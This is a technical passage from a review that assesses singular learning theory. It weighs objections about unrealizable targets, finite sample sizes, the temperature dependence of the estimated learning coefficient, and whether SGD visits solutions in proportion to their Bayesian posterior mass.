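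Exact ties like this one need a symmetry or a coincidence, but near ties behave in much the same way while the gap in population loss is well below σ/√n per example (10⁻⁴ in the worked case). Defenders of SLT can reply that the local formula already accounts for the chance difference, because it includes each region's own training loss, n·L_n(w*). That is correct if relatively finite variance holds within each region. A λ gap of 100 would also contribute about 1,380 nats at a million examples, far more than the noise. So λ still matters despite the √n term, but equal population loss does not guarantee that λ determines which region the posterior favors.

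### Exact and approximate degeneracy

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that Watanabe's prediction is true for a fixed network and unlimited data. But researchers usually derive the degeneracy from an idealised loss, while the theorem uses the true one. A randomly chosen loss function would be exactly singular with probability zero, so any small mismatch in the architecture or the data should restore the nonsingular answer in the limit. Vaintrob allows for "gauge" corrections from the architecture, such as those from rescaling a ReLU unit's weights, but he considers them small compared with the measured effects.

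A model with one weight shows how this happens. Suppose the network outputs w² for every input, and the loss is squared error. If the true average output is exactly 0, the excess loss is K = w⁴ and λ = 1/4. If the true average is −0.0005, the model cannot reach it, since w² is never negative. The best setting is still w = 0, but now

K = (w² + 0.0005)² − 0.0005² = w⁴ + δw², with δ = 10⁻³.

When w is close enough to zero, the quadratic term dominates, so λ = 1/2. A true average of +0.0005 also gives λ = 1/2, because K has two ordinary quadratic minima, at w = ±0.022. Among small values of the true average, only 0 gives λ = 1/4.

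The quartic and quadratic terms are equal at w² = δ, where K is about δ² = 10⁻⁶. The volume of almost optimal weights therefore scales as it would in a quartic well when n is far below a million, and as it would in a quadratic well when n is far above a million. The table gives the local exponent for the unrealizable case, which is the slope of log V against log ε at ε = 1/n.

| Number of examples | Local volume exponent |
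|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.26 |
| 10⁵ | 0.29 |
| 10⁶ | 0.36 |
| 10⁷ | 0.46 |
| 10⁸ | 0.50 |

Vaintrob is right that the theorem's λ is 1/2 for every positive δ, so someone who finds an exponent near 1/4 in an experiment has not measured the theorem's λ. But the degeneracy is real at the scale of the data, because with ten thousand examples the posterior behaves almost exactly as it would if the well were quartic. Detecting that the true average is −0.0005 instead of 0 takes around a million examples, and the exponent changes at about the same point.

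The estimate λ̂ would also reflect the finite scale. Its tempered posterior weights a million examples as if there were about 72,000, so λ̂ would be near 0.29, ignoring sampling error and the pull towards w*. Lau and colleagues describe a related quantity, the "learning capacity" of Chen and colleagues, as a finite-n version of the learning coefficient. A finite-n exponent is legitimate to measure and may well predict what a Bayesian learner does, but it changes with n, and Watanabe's theorem gives no bound on how far it is from λ.

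Vaintrob adds that, in the worst case, guaranteeing the singular prediction can take a number of examples exponential in some power of the parameter count. He concedes that this is not a strong argument by itself, because such worst cases often do not arise in practice. His stronger claim is that approximate models with exact singularities fail in two realistic examples, matrix factorisation and networks that learn modular addition.

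### A matrix with no gap in its singular values

One simple case is a two-layer linear network that has to learn a fixed matrix M as the product of two trainable matrices. M splits into independent components, whose strengths are its singular values. Vaintrob notes that the exact Bayesian answer for this network depends only on these singular values. If some of them are exactly zero, the solutions have extra degeneracy, and SLT gives a formula for the free energy that accounts for it. The formula applies once n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero singular value. The theory thus relies on each component being either exactly absent or strong enough to show clearly in the data.

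The weight matrices of trained networks do not seem to have such a gap. According to Vaintrob, the bulk of their singular values follows a power law, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. The example still has some practical relevance, because engineers often approximate weight matrices by products of smaller matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) when they use it to adjust a trained model.

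With α = 0.4, the first singular value is 1, the hundredth is 0.16 and the thousandth is 0.06. If we keep the first hundred and treat the rest as zero, the largest value we discard is 99.6% of the smallest value we keep. For the singular values to fall by a factor of 100, from clearly visible to negligible, i must grow by a factor of 100,000. A matrix with a few thousand rows and columns has only a few thousand singular values, too few to cover that range.

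Vaintrob reports that the singular prediction fails badly here. Setting the small singular values to zero is a poor approximation, the remaining ones are not large enough to create a gap, and even the predicted growth of the free energy with n is wrong. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If a component becomes visible in the data once its singular value exceeds about 1/√n, the number of visible components grows like n^(1/(2α)) until all of them are visible. Each new component adds to the complexity penalty, so no single λ describes the whole range of n.

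Vaintrob's example is not a proof, and he says he is "blackboxing a lot of math" and plans to write a more careful version. He also suggests two possible replies. The part of the spectrum that does not follow the power law might matter most, or factorising a matrix might be a poor model of Bayesian learning in general. Still, the example exposes a gap in the existing evidence. The deep linear networks on which λ̂ performed well had realizable targets, so those tests do not show how well a singular formula works when the network can only approximate its target.

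### Power laws and later theory

Murfet and colleagues suggest that when no setting of the weights matches the truth exactly, the mismatch may produce new behaviour in singular learning theory rather than simply spoil the theory. They write that power laws may be a sign of this behaviour, citing Hestness and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues, who found in experiments that the loss of language models falls as a power of the amount of data or computation. Murfet and colleagues do not derive these power laws or find any of their own.

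The paper reports small simulations with unrealizable truths. Networks with three inputs and three outputs were trained, their early layers were frozen, and their last one or two layers were sampled. The average prediction error was then fitted to a straight line in 1/n. When the frozen part had one hidden layer, the line explained 80 to 97% of the variation, both for the sampled networks and for the single trained one. With five hidden layers, it explained only 9 to 28%. The fitted slopes were also several times smaller with five layers, so noise may have hidden a 1/n trend. The paper prints identical figures for full-batch and minibatch training, which looks like a copying error. These results are too weak to establish a different power law.

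Some mathematical results do give powers other than 1/n. In Watanabe's example with the moving centre, the error approaches its limit at the rate n^(−2/3). When there are several optimal distributions, Nagayasu and Watanabe obtain n^(−1/2), assuming that the error has a regular expansion, and they predict that no case is slower. But neither result can explain the language-model curves, because the expected loss of Bayesian prediction rises with n in both, while the measured losses of language models fall with more data. The expected loss starts below the best loss that any single setting achieves and rises towards it. This is possible because an average of several imperfect distributions can predict better than any of them.

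Other researchers have worked around the variance condition or replaced it. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) notes that one can proceed without renormalizability, but with considerably greater technical difficulty. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning. Its proof needs a separate assumption so that the sampled objective simplifies in the same coordinates as the average one. This assumption holds if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy, which is again a form of realizability.

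## Do real networks see enough data for the large-sample formula to apply?

Watanabe's theorems keep the number of weights d fixed while the number of examples n grows without bound. In practice n is finite and often smaller than d. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse gives a network with 500,000 weights and 50,000 training images as a typical case. Large language models often train on more tokens (words or pieces of words) than they have weights, but neighbouring tokens in a document are far from independent, so it is hard to say what n is.

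The theorems give no sample size at which the free energy formula becomes accurate. They guarantee that the O_p(1) remainder stays bounded as n grows, but the bound can be enormous when the number of parameters d is enormous.

### The size of the constant term

Suppose a network has a million weights, and two regions of its weight space, A and B, fit the training data equally well. A has the lower λ, but B is 1% wider in every direction. Since the logarithm of 1.01 is about 0.01, the extra width adds about 0.01 nats per weight to B's log volume, or about 10⁴ nats in total. A's advantage from its lower λ is the gap in λ times log n, where n is the number of training examples. The table shows how large n must be for A to hold more posterior mass than B.

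| Gap in λ | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 |
| 500 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The largest possible λ at a minimum of this network is 500,000, so even a gap of 1,000 is small in proportion. If the gaps in λ and in the constants both grow in proportion to d, the required n is the same for networks of every size, so a large d doesn't by itself prevent the formula from applying. But anyone who ranks solutions by λ alone is assuming that the solutions' constants differ by much less than λ log n does, and SLT doesn't establish this.

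A high λ also moves the posterior away from the minimum. If the volume grows like ε^λ, the posterior weight at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1)·e^(−nε), and the average excess loss is λ/n. With 50,000 examples and λ = 1,000, that is 0.02 nats per example, which may be close enough to the minimum for the volume law to hold. With λ = 100,000 it is 2 nats, nearly the 2.3 nats a classifier gets by guessing evenly among ten classes. The volume law describes the limit as ε goes to zero, and there is no reason to expect it to hold at so large an excess loss. The problem is worse for λ̂, because its tempered posterior has an average excess loss about eleven times higher at this sample size.

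### A test with 18 weights

Murfet replied to Skalse that mathematics alone can't settle whether the large-sample formulas hold in practice, so experiments are needed. He said that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small sample sizes, but that whether it gives useful insight into larger models, with the amounts of data language models use, was still an open question.

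His evidence comes from Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network compresses six input features into two hidden dimensions and outputs a reconstruction of them. It has 18 parameters, made up of twelve weights and six biases. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six features, and a pentagon represents only five.

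The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.04819 against 0.06874, but a higher λ, 8.5 against 7. Chen and colleagues also estimate the difference in the constant terms, using half the squared length of the weights, which is the penalty from a standard normal prior. This favours the pentagon by 2.75 nats. The two free energies are equal when

0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.75,

which gives n = 601. Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior directly, using ten datasets at each sample size. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

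Without the constant, the formula would predict a transition at about 445 examples. If both solutions had the λ of a regular model with 18 parameters, the λ terms would cancel and the predicted transition would be at 134. The prediction is therefore close to the observed number only when the formula includes both the difference in degeneracy and a constant that Chen and colleagues describe as "not well-understood".

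The match is less certain because the paper defines the model's probabilities using half the squared error but uses the full squared error in its free energy calculation. If the sampler used the model as printed, the difference in loss is half as large, and the formula predicts a transition near 1,300 examples, about twice the observed number. The missing factor of one half may only be a mistake in the write-up.

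It is also an easy test for the theory. There are more than 30 examples per parameter at the transition, and both polygons are simple kinds of singularity, for which λ is half the number of directions that affect the loss. The loss depends on two more weights and one more bias at the hexagon than at the pentagon, so the hexagon's λ is 3/2 higher. Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the agreement below about 400 examples, because their classification of the samples becomes uncertain and the formula may no longer describe the posterior.

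The constants differ by about 0.15 nats per parameter, fifteen times the gap assumed in the million-weight example. This matters little here because the gap in λ is also large, at 0.08 per parameter, so the λ term exceeds the gap in the constants from about six examples onwards. We don't know whether competing solutions in large networks differ in λ by a similar proportion.

### Modular addition and mean-field theory

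Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the formula fails in large networks because they are high-dimensional. Besides matrix factorisation, his main example is a network that learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. He relies on a calculation using mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many particles with their average effect. His description of the calculation fits the one in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023).

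Rubin and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer that adds two numbers modulo a prime P. They assume it is trained with noisy gradient steps until its weights follow a Bayesian posterior. In the limit of many hidden neurons and small output weights, each neuron's input weights become an independent draw from one shared distribution. The neurons influence one another only through the whole network's remaining average error. This error and the distribution depend on each other, so the calculation looks for values of both that are consistent.

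Lowering the noise level σ² changes the shared distribution in a similar way to adding data. The prior pulls every neuron's weights towards zero, while the remaining error favours neurons that respond to both input numbers with waves of the same frequency, which are useful for modular addition. For P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the prior dominates while σ² is above about 0.227. Between 0.227 and 0.175, a randomly chosen neuron may be dominated by the prior or carry waves, and below 0.175 nearly all neurons carry waves. Rubin and colleagues compare the intermediate stage to water vapour in which droplets have begun to form.

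If the neurons are independent draws, their contributions to the free energy add up, so the leading term is the number of neurons times a quantity computed by integrating over their shared distribution. Vaintrob points out that this quantity can be irrational, whereas λ must be rational, and that it isn't determined by the neighbourhood of any single singular point. He adds that, in a certain idealisation, the mean-field prediction holds for any n below some exponential function of the number of neurons.

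A simpler network shows how this can happen without contradicting Watanabe. Suppose the output is the average of N = 10,000 squared weights, each weight has a standard normal prior, and the correct output is 2. A random draw from the prior gives an output close to 1. The smallest change to the prior that raises the average output to 2, measured by KL divergence, is to increase the variance of every weight from 1 to 2. The divergence is then ½(2 − 1 − log 2) = 0.153 nats per weight, or about 1,530 nats in total.

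The exact solutions form a sphere, and only the distance from the sphere affects the loss, so λ = 1/2. With a million examples and unit noise, λ log n is 6.9 nats. The formula is correct in the limit, but here the formula's constant term makes up nearly all of the free energy. The posterior also doesn't concentrate around any one solution, since two typical samples are about 200 units apart, farther than the roughly 141 units between each sample and the origin.

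Vaintrob says experiments confirm the mean-field predictions, but for modular addition the support is indirect. Rubin and colleagues solved their equations numerically for this task and found the results consistent with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov. They trained their own networks on a different task, a cubic function of 150 inputs. Results from 200 networks with 700 neurons each, trained on 3,000 examples, agreed well with the theory before the transition, and the match improved as Rubin and colleagues scaled everything up. Those networks had about 35 weights per example, so a Bayesian theory can make accurate predictions in this regime without λ. The step from the mean-field calculation to the behaviour of λ̂ is Vaintrob's own.

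### Does λ̂ level off with temperature?

Researchers can test one of SLT's predictions about λ̂ without knowing the true λ. Near a minimum, the average excess loss under the tempered posterior should be λ/(nβ). λ̂ is this loss multiplied by nβ, so it should be the same at different temperatures, provided that n is large enough and β is not too small. Vaintrob claims that λ̂ does not even approximately level off in the cases of interest, but he gives no measurements to support this.

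The network of squared weights behaves as he describes. The theorem's value is 1/2, but at a million examples, sampling from the whole posterior gives an estimate of about 42 at the usual β of 1/log n and about 3.6 at β = 1. The prior pulls the average output slightly below 2, and this small shift across ten thousand weights raises the loss by much more than the fluctuations that λ̂ is supposed to measure. At the usual β, the estimate comes close to 1/2 only at around a billion examples.

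Published work gives reason to expect some drift for real networks. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that Watanabe's theorem makes the estimate asymptotically unbiased at the prescribed β. In practice, researchers often choose another β because the sampler behaves better, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) treats n, β and the strength of the pull towards w* as settings of the procedure. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) argue that the choice is still valid because a theorem of Watanabe's allows β to be any fixed multiple of 1/log n. That argument also applies only in the limit.

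Chen and Murfet break down the statistics of text into patterns of different strengths, which they call modes. They prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that λ̂ is insensitive to modes weaker than a threshold. The estimate therefore describes the loss for a data distribution without the weak modes. This would explain why λ̂ can be reliable at weights that do not exactly minimise the population loss. Chen and Murfet call the inverse temperature a "resolution dial" because it affects how much detail the estimate picks up.

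This supports part of Vaintrob's case, because λ̂ in a language model is then not the λ of the true distribution. It also gives SLT a possible defence, since the simplified loss may have singularities that govern the posterior at the scale of the data. The two accounts predict different behaviour as β changes. If strong and weak patterns are well separated, λ̂ should stay level over a range of temperatures, then move to a new level as the weaker patterns start to affect it. If pattern strengths follow a power law with no gap, as Vaintrob believes of weight matrices, λ̂ should drift steadily.

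To test this on a large network, researchers would have to vary β over several orders of magnitude while keeping the sampler working, which is not easy even in small models. Chen and colleagues got negative λ̂ values at the most degenerate solutions of their 18-parameter network until they adjusted the sampler's step size. A failure to level off could therefore come from the sampling rather than the posterior. Murfet, Wei and colleagues found a nearly linear rise in loss in their 21-parameter networks, which is consistent with SLT, but the test is too small to answer Vaintrob's objection.

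Vaintrob thinks λ̂ has some use even if the singular formula fails. He would call it a heat capacity, which in physics measures how a system's energy responds to temperature, and which is well defined whether or not singularities explain its value. He cites his work with Nina Panickssery, which compared networks that generalised on modular addition with networks that memorised, and found that λ̂ tracked the description length of the algorithm a network had learned. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project, likewise describes λ̂ as a thermodynamic quantity, one that is proven to converge to the learning coefficient only for idealised singular systems.

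In *the generalization phase diagram*, Vaintrob calls tempering, which weakens the influence of the data, one of the most valuable contributions of SLT so far. He compares it to limiting the memory of a program that conjugates French verbs. With very little memory, the program should keep the rule for regular verbs, which covers many cases in little space, and drop the irregular ones. Tempering should similarly remove the mechanisms in a network that improve the loss least for their complexity. On this view, an estimate that changes with temperature contains information about what the network has learned, even if none of its values is the learning coefficient. He also hopes that singularities may turn out to matter in some smaller set of variables other than the weights.

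### Unlimited data and classical learning theory

Skalse thinks that even if the large-sample theorems applied, they would not solve the puzzle of why neural networks generalise from so little data. They would explain only why networks generalise when data are unlimited, and classical learning theory already shows this for any sufficiently well-behaved learner.

He cites a theorem about learners that sort inputs into two classes and choose the function with the fewest training errors. It uses the VC dimension, h, which is the largest number of inputs that the learner's functions can label in every possible way. As Skalse states it, a number of examples of order

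(h/a²)·(1 + log(1/δ))

is enough for the learner's true error rate to be within a of the best achievable, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for every data distribution. If h is finite, the right-hand side is too, so enough data always brings the error close to the best possible.

A commenter replied that such bounds are far too loose for neural networks. Suppose h is about 500,000, the number of weights in Skalse's example, and we want to be 95% sure of an error rate within five percentage points of the best. Ignoring the constant factor, the theorem requires about 800 million training examples, but the network in his example has 50,000. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) also notes that classical bounds of this kind become vacuous for large models that fit their training data exactly, even though such models often generalise well.

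Skalse accepted the point and limited his claim to cases with enough data to outweigh the learner's inductive bias, its preference among functions that fit the data equally well. He agrees that, with less data, classical theory does not explain generalisation either. His objection to SLT still applies, because SLT's theorems also concern the large-sample limit.

SLT gives a more informative answer in that limit, because the λ in its error formula, λ/n, can be far below d/2. With λ = 1,000 and 50,000 examples, the expected error is 0.02 nats per example above the best achievable loss, while the classical bound guarantees nothing. But the classical bound holds at every sample size, whereas λ/n is an approximation with no stated error at 50,000 examples. Murfet thinks SLT comes close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all, if the doubts about the limit are settled.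 He agrees with Skalse that it does not yet explain why neural networks generalise on real data.

The objection also does little to weaken the claim about basin volume, because classical theory bounds the error of whichever function the learner chooses and does not compare the posterior mass of two solutions that fit equally well.

### Theories for more weights than examples

Murfet recommended two papers by his colleague Liam Hodgkinson to readers who share Skalse's worry about the large-sample limit. The first, *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2023), studies models that have more parameters than examples and fit the training data exactly. It proves that every such model has a dual with fewer parameters than examples and the same marginal likelihood (the total posterior weight before normalisation). Classical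 approximations that fail for the original model often work for the dual.

A linear model shows why this helps. Let X be the n × d matrix of inputs, with d larger than n, and let the weights w have a standard normal prior. The outputs Xw then have a normal distribution with covariance XXᵀ, which is an n × n matrix however large d is. Minus the logarithm of the density at the observed outputs y is

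½·yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y + ½·log det(XXᵀ) + (n/2)·log 2π.

The first term is half the squared length of the shortest weight vector that fits the data. The second measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. The formula is exact whenever d ≥ n and XXᵀ is invertible, so d doesn't have to stay fixed as n grows. It has no separate λ log n term, and its main contributions are ones that the large-sample formula includes in its constant.

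Hodgkinson and colleagues use the dual to derive a criterion for comparing models that accounts for the prior and the model's geometry and spectrum. The second paper, *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (2023), uses the same techniques to bound the prediction error for a wide class of models and priors. According to *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, the complexity term in such a bound matches the criterion up to scaling and smaller terms.

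These results best suit networks that have many more weights than examples and reach zero training error. They are less suited to language models, which usually do not fit their training text exactly. They are also mainly meant for comparing whole models and choices of prior, while the basin-volume claim compares different solutions within one network. The mean-field calculations are closer to what that comparison requires, but so far they cover only simple networks and tasks.

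## In theory, does SGD visit solutions in proportion to their posterior mass?

The free energy formula predicts the outcome of training only if SGD tends to end up where the posterior mass lies. Langevin dynamics, a simpler process, provably does if it runs long enough. SGD resembles Langevin dynamics, but the two differ most along the degenerate directions that SLT is about.

### Langevin dynamics and the posterior

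Langevin dynamics describes a point that slides downhill while random kicks push it around:

dw = −∇U(w) dt + √(2T) dB.

Here U is the height of the landscape, T is the temperature and dB is Gaussian noise. The noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction) and has the same strength everywhere.

If many such points are spread over weight space with density p(w), the slope produces a flow of −p∇U, and the noise produces a flow of −T∇p, from crowded places to emptier ones. When p is proportional to exp(−U/T), T∇p equals −p∇U, so the two flows cancel everywhere and the density stops changing. With U = n·L_n(w) − log φ(w), this stationary density is the posterior at T = 1 and a tempered posterior at other temperatures.

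Smith and Le (2017) show in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, after a long enough run of Langevin dynamics, the probability of finding the weights in a given basin is proportional to the integral of the unnormalised posterior over that basin. λ would therefore affect Langevin dynamics exactly as it affects a Bayesian learner.

SGD's noise comes from the choice of batch. With learning rate η and batch size b, each step moves the weights by −η times the sum of the gradient of L_n and a random error with covariance C(w)/b, where C(w) measures how much the gradients of single examples differ. If C(w) were a constant c times the identity matrix and the steps were small, the stationary density of SGD would be proportional to exp(−2b·L_n/(ηc)).

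The posterior has n in place of 2b/(ηc). With η = 0.1, b = 128 and c = 1, SGD would sample as though it had 2,560 training examples, whatever the actual number. This would not weaken the basin-volume argument much, since the λ log n term would keep its form with a smaller n. The main difficulty is that C is not a fixed multiple of the identity.

### Noise that depends on direction

Consider one weight with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature. An SGD step multiplies w by 1 − ηh and adds noise with variance η²C/b. The variance σ² of w stops changing when

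σ² = (1 − ηh)²σ² + η²C/b, so σ² = ηC/(bh(2 − ηh)).

Near a minimum with curvature h, SGD with a small learning rate η and batch size b has a stationary variance of about ηC/(2bh), where C is the variance of the per-example gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) derives the matrix version of this formula. With n training examples, the posterior variance is 1/(nh), so SGD reproduces the posterior's shape only if C is the same in every direction.

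If two directions have curvatures 1 and 100, the posterior is ten times as wide in the flatter one. SGD's distribution is too if C is equal in both directions, but if C is proportional to the curvature h, the curvature cancels and SGD spreads equally in both. The table gives the ratio of the two standard deviations for these and related cases, using the small-step formula except where noted.

| Process | Spread in flat direction : spread in steep direction |
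|---|---|
| Posterior | 10 : 1 |
| SGD, C equal in both directions | 10 : 1 |
| The same with η = 0.01, using the exact formula | 7.1 : 1 |
| SGD, C proportional to h | 1 : 1 |
| SGD, C proportional to h^1.5 | 1 : 3.2 |
| C proportional to h, gradients divided by √C | 3.2 : 1 |
| C proportional to h, gradients divided by C | 10 : 1 |

There is good reason to expect C to follow h, because for a realizable truth and a log-likelihood loss, both equal the Fisher information matrix at the best weights. This matrix measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to each change of the weights. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, compared the noise covariance with the Fisher matrix in small image classifiers and report that the two were close to proportional in every configuration they tried, though not with the constant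 their theory predicted. However, *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports that noise grows faster than in proportion to curvature. In that case, SGD would spread more in steep directions than in flat ones, which is the reverse of what the posterior does.

The loss at which training settles doesn't reveal this difference. In the small-step formula, the average excess loss in each direction is ½hσ² = ηC/(4b), so the total excess loss depends on the total noise, not on how that noise is divided among directions. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a simulation with ten directions whose curvatures range from 1 to 100. Isotropic and anisotropic noise of the same total strength produced nearly the same curvature-weighted error, within 1% of the predicted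 level.

### Step size, momentum and adaptive scaling

Finite steps widen the distribution most where the curvature h is high. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the exact variance is 0.5% above the small-step value when h = 1 and twice the small-step value when h = 100. When ηh exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, so no stationary distribution exists.

Momentum, which carries over a fraction of the previous update into each new one, is less of a problem. Mandt and colleagues show that, for a quadratic loss and small steps, momentum changes the scale of the stationary covariance but not its shape. A momentum coefficient of 0.9 makes the variance ten times larger, which has the same effect as a higher temperature.

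Adaptive methods such as Adam, the usual choice for language models, divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, this size is roughly proportional to √C, and dividing by it brings SGD partway back to the posterior's shape (second-last row of the table). Dividing by C itself would restore the shape completely. Mandt and colleagues prove a general version of this result: multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the full noise covariance, suitably scaled, gives samples from the exact posterior. Computing that matrix is impractical for a large network, and the proof assumes that the noise covariance is constant.

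### The early derivations and their assumption

Mandt and colleagues wanted to draw approximate posterior samples with little computation, not to explain deep learning. They modelled SGD near a minimum by assuming Gaussian noise, constant noise covariance, small steps and a quadratic loss that curves upwards in every direction. They then chose the learning rate that minimizes the KL divergence between the stationary distribution and the posterior. In tests on linear regression, the observed covariance closely matched their formula.

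Even the best learning rate can leave a large error. Suppose C equals h in the two-direction example. The optimal rate then gives SGD a variance of about 0.02/n in both directions, while the posterior variance is 1/n in the flat direction and 0.01/n in the steep one. In standard deviation, SGD is about seven times too narrow in the flat direction and 1.4 times too wide in the steep one.

The assumption that the loss curves upward in every direction rules out the minima that SLT describes. If a direction has neither curvature nor noise, C/h is 0/0. SGD doesn't move the weight along that direction, whereas the posterior spreads over whatever range the prior allows. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) lists this among the differences between SGD and a Bayesian learner, noting that SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction.

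Mandt and colleagues also analyse SGLD, the sampler used to compute λ̂. Its stationary distribution approaches the posterior as the step size goes to zero. With a constant step size, the batch noise remains and the samples spread more widely than the posterior. Near an ordinary minimum, this raises λ̂.

Smith and Le focus more on the choice between minima. They approximate a basin's posterior mass from the depth of its minimum and the logarithms of the curvatures there. This formula also assumes a nondegenerate minimum, since a curvature of zero would make the mass infinite. They acknowledge that SGD's noise is neither isotropic nor constant, and rely on Keskar and colleagues' experimental finding that the noise still drives SGD away from sharp minima.

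They trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate. In further runs with larger training sets, it also grew in proportion to the number of examples. These results support the idea that ηn/b sets the strength of the noise, but they don't show that SGD visits basins in proportion to posterior mass, because many other theories in which moderate noise helps would predict the same results.

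The same approximation still appears in work on SLT. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls SGD "formally" a sampler from a tempered posterior, assuming small batches and a noise covariance that varies slowly with the weights. Slow variation is not enough, because in the quadratic example the covariance is constant and SGD's distribution still has the wrong shape unless the noise is equal in every direction.

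### Noise that depends on position

When the noise strength D(w) varies with the weight w, the probability flow it produces in one dimension is −(Dp)′ instead of −Dp′, where p is the probability density. The extra term, −D′p, moves probability from regions with strong noise to regions with weak noise. If the loss were constant, the stationary density would be proportional to 1/D, so SGD would spend more time where the gradient noise is weak.

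*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) proves a related result for a different sampler. Isotropic batch noise leaves the sampler's stationary distribution equal to the posterior, but noise that varies with position adds a drift that moves the distribution away from the posterior. In experiments, the sampler was substantially more biased under anisotropic noise, and rescaling the gradients to make the noise closer to isotropic reduced the bias.

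This effect can make SGD favour singular points more strongly than the posterior does. The earlier network outputs w² for every input, and the true average output is 0, so K = w⁴. An SGD step multiplies w by 1 + 4η(ȳ − w²), where ȳ is the average label in the batch, so the noise vanishes at w = 0. If the labels have variance 1 and average 0 over the whole training set, then once w is small, random multiplication shrinks it by a factor of e about every b/(8η²) steps. With η = 0.1 and b = 100, that is 1,250 steps. SGD keeps shrinking w towards 0, while the posterior for 10,000 examples still has a width of about 0.1.

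If the training labels average more than about 2η/b above 0, the outward pull is stronger and w settles elsewhere instead of collapsing. With these settings, this happens in about 42% of training sets of 10,000 examples. The example has only one weight, but it shows that failing to match the posterior doesn't necessarily weaken the preference for degenerate solutions.

*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a model with two connected valleys, one flatter than the other. When the noise is proportional to the Hessian, SGD's stationary probability of being in the flatter valley is always higher than the equilibrium probability under isotropic noise. But the paper measures flatness by curvature, and smaller curvature doesn't imply a smaller λ.

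### Does SGD reach a stationary state at all?

All these formulas describe training that has run long enough for its starting point not to matter. In a direction with curvature h, this takes about 1/(ηh) steps. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, that is 100 steps for a curvature of 1, but a hundred million for a curvature of one millionth. The directions in which the posterior spreads most widely are therefore the last to reach equilibrium, and most training runs stop well before they do. Engineers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which slows movement in these directions further.

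The weights can also keep circulating after their density becomes stationary. In Langevin dynamics, the probability flow is zero at every point once the density is stationary, but flow around closed loops also leaves the density unchanged. Such loops arise even near a quadratic minimum when the main directions of the noise and the curvature do not line up. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* cites work by Chaudhari and Soatto and by Kunin and colleagues in which weights oscillate around critical points in this way.

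The noise may not be Gaussian either. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews experiments in which gradient noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large fluctuations are more common than under a Gaussian. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) drops the continuous-time approximation and uses the individual steps to derive how the weight distribution changes. Smith and Le found that averaging over batches of 30 images made the gradient of one weight look roughly Gaussian, but they checked only a small network immediately after initialisation.

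### Subdiffusion and a tempered posterior

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to reconnect SGD with the posterior at degenerate minima, where the earlier derivations fail. They start from how far a network's weights travel during training, a distance that grows like √t under ordinary diffusion. They find that it grows more slowly late in training, which is called subdiffusion, and model this as diffusion through a porous material whose pores are the regions of low loss.

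Their model combines λ with a second exponent, the spectral dimension d_s. This describes how quickly SGD explores a region of low loss, since the volume visited by time t grows like t^(d_s/2). From the physics of diffusion on fractals they take the relation

distance ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ)).

For a small language model trained on children's stories, they report λ̂ = 32 and d_s = 21.4. This gives an exponent of 0.33, so 100 times as many steps move the weights about 4.7 times as far, compared with 10 times as far under ordinary diffusion.

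Hennick and De Baerdemacker's fits are very close, explaining at least 98% of the variation for the language and vision models they tabulate. But the fits are better evidence for subdiffusion than for the role of λ, because they calculate d_s by multiplying the slope of log distance against log time by 2λ̂, and λ̂ cancels when they use d_s to predict the distance. Their theoretical bound, d_s ≤ λ, then only requires the slope to be at most one half. They have more direct evidence for the role of λ from networks trained on handwritten digits, where total distance and λ̂ were strongly correlated under SGD, though not under Adam.

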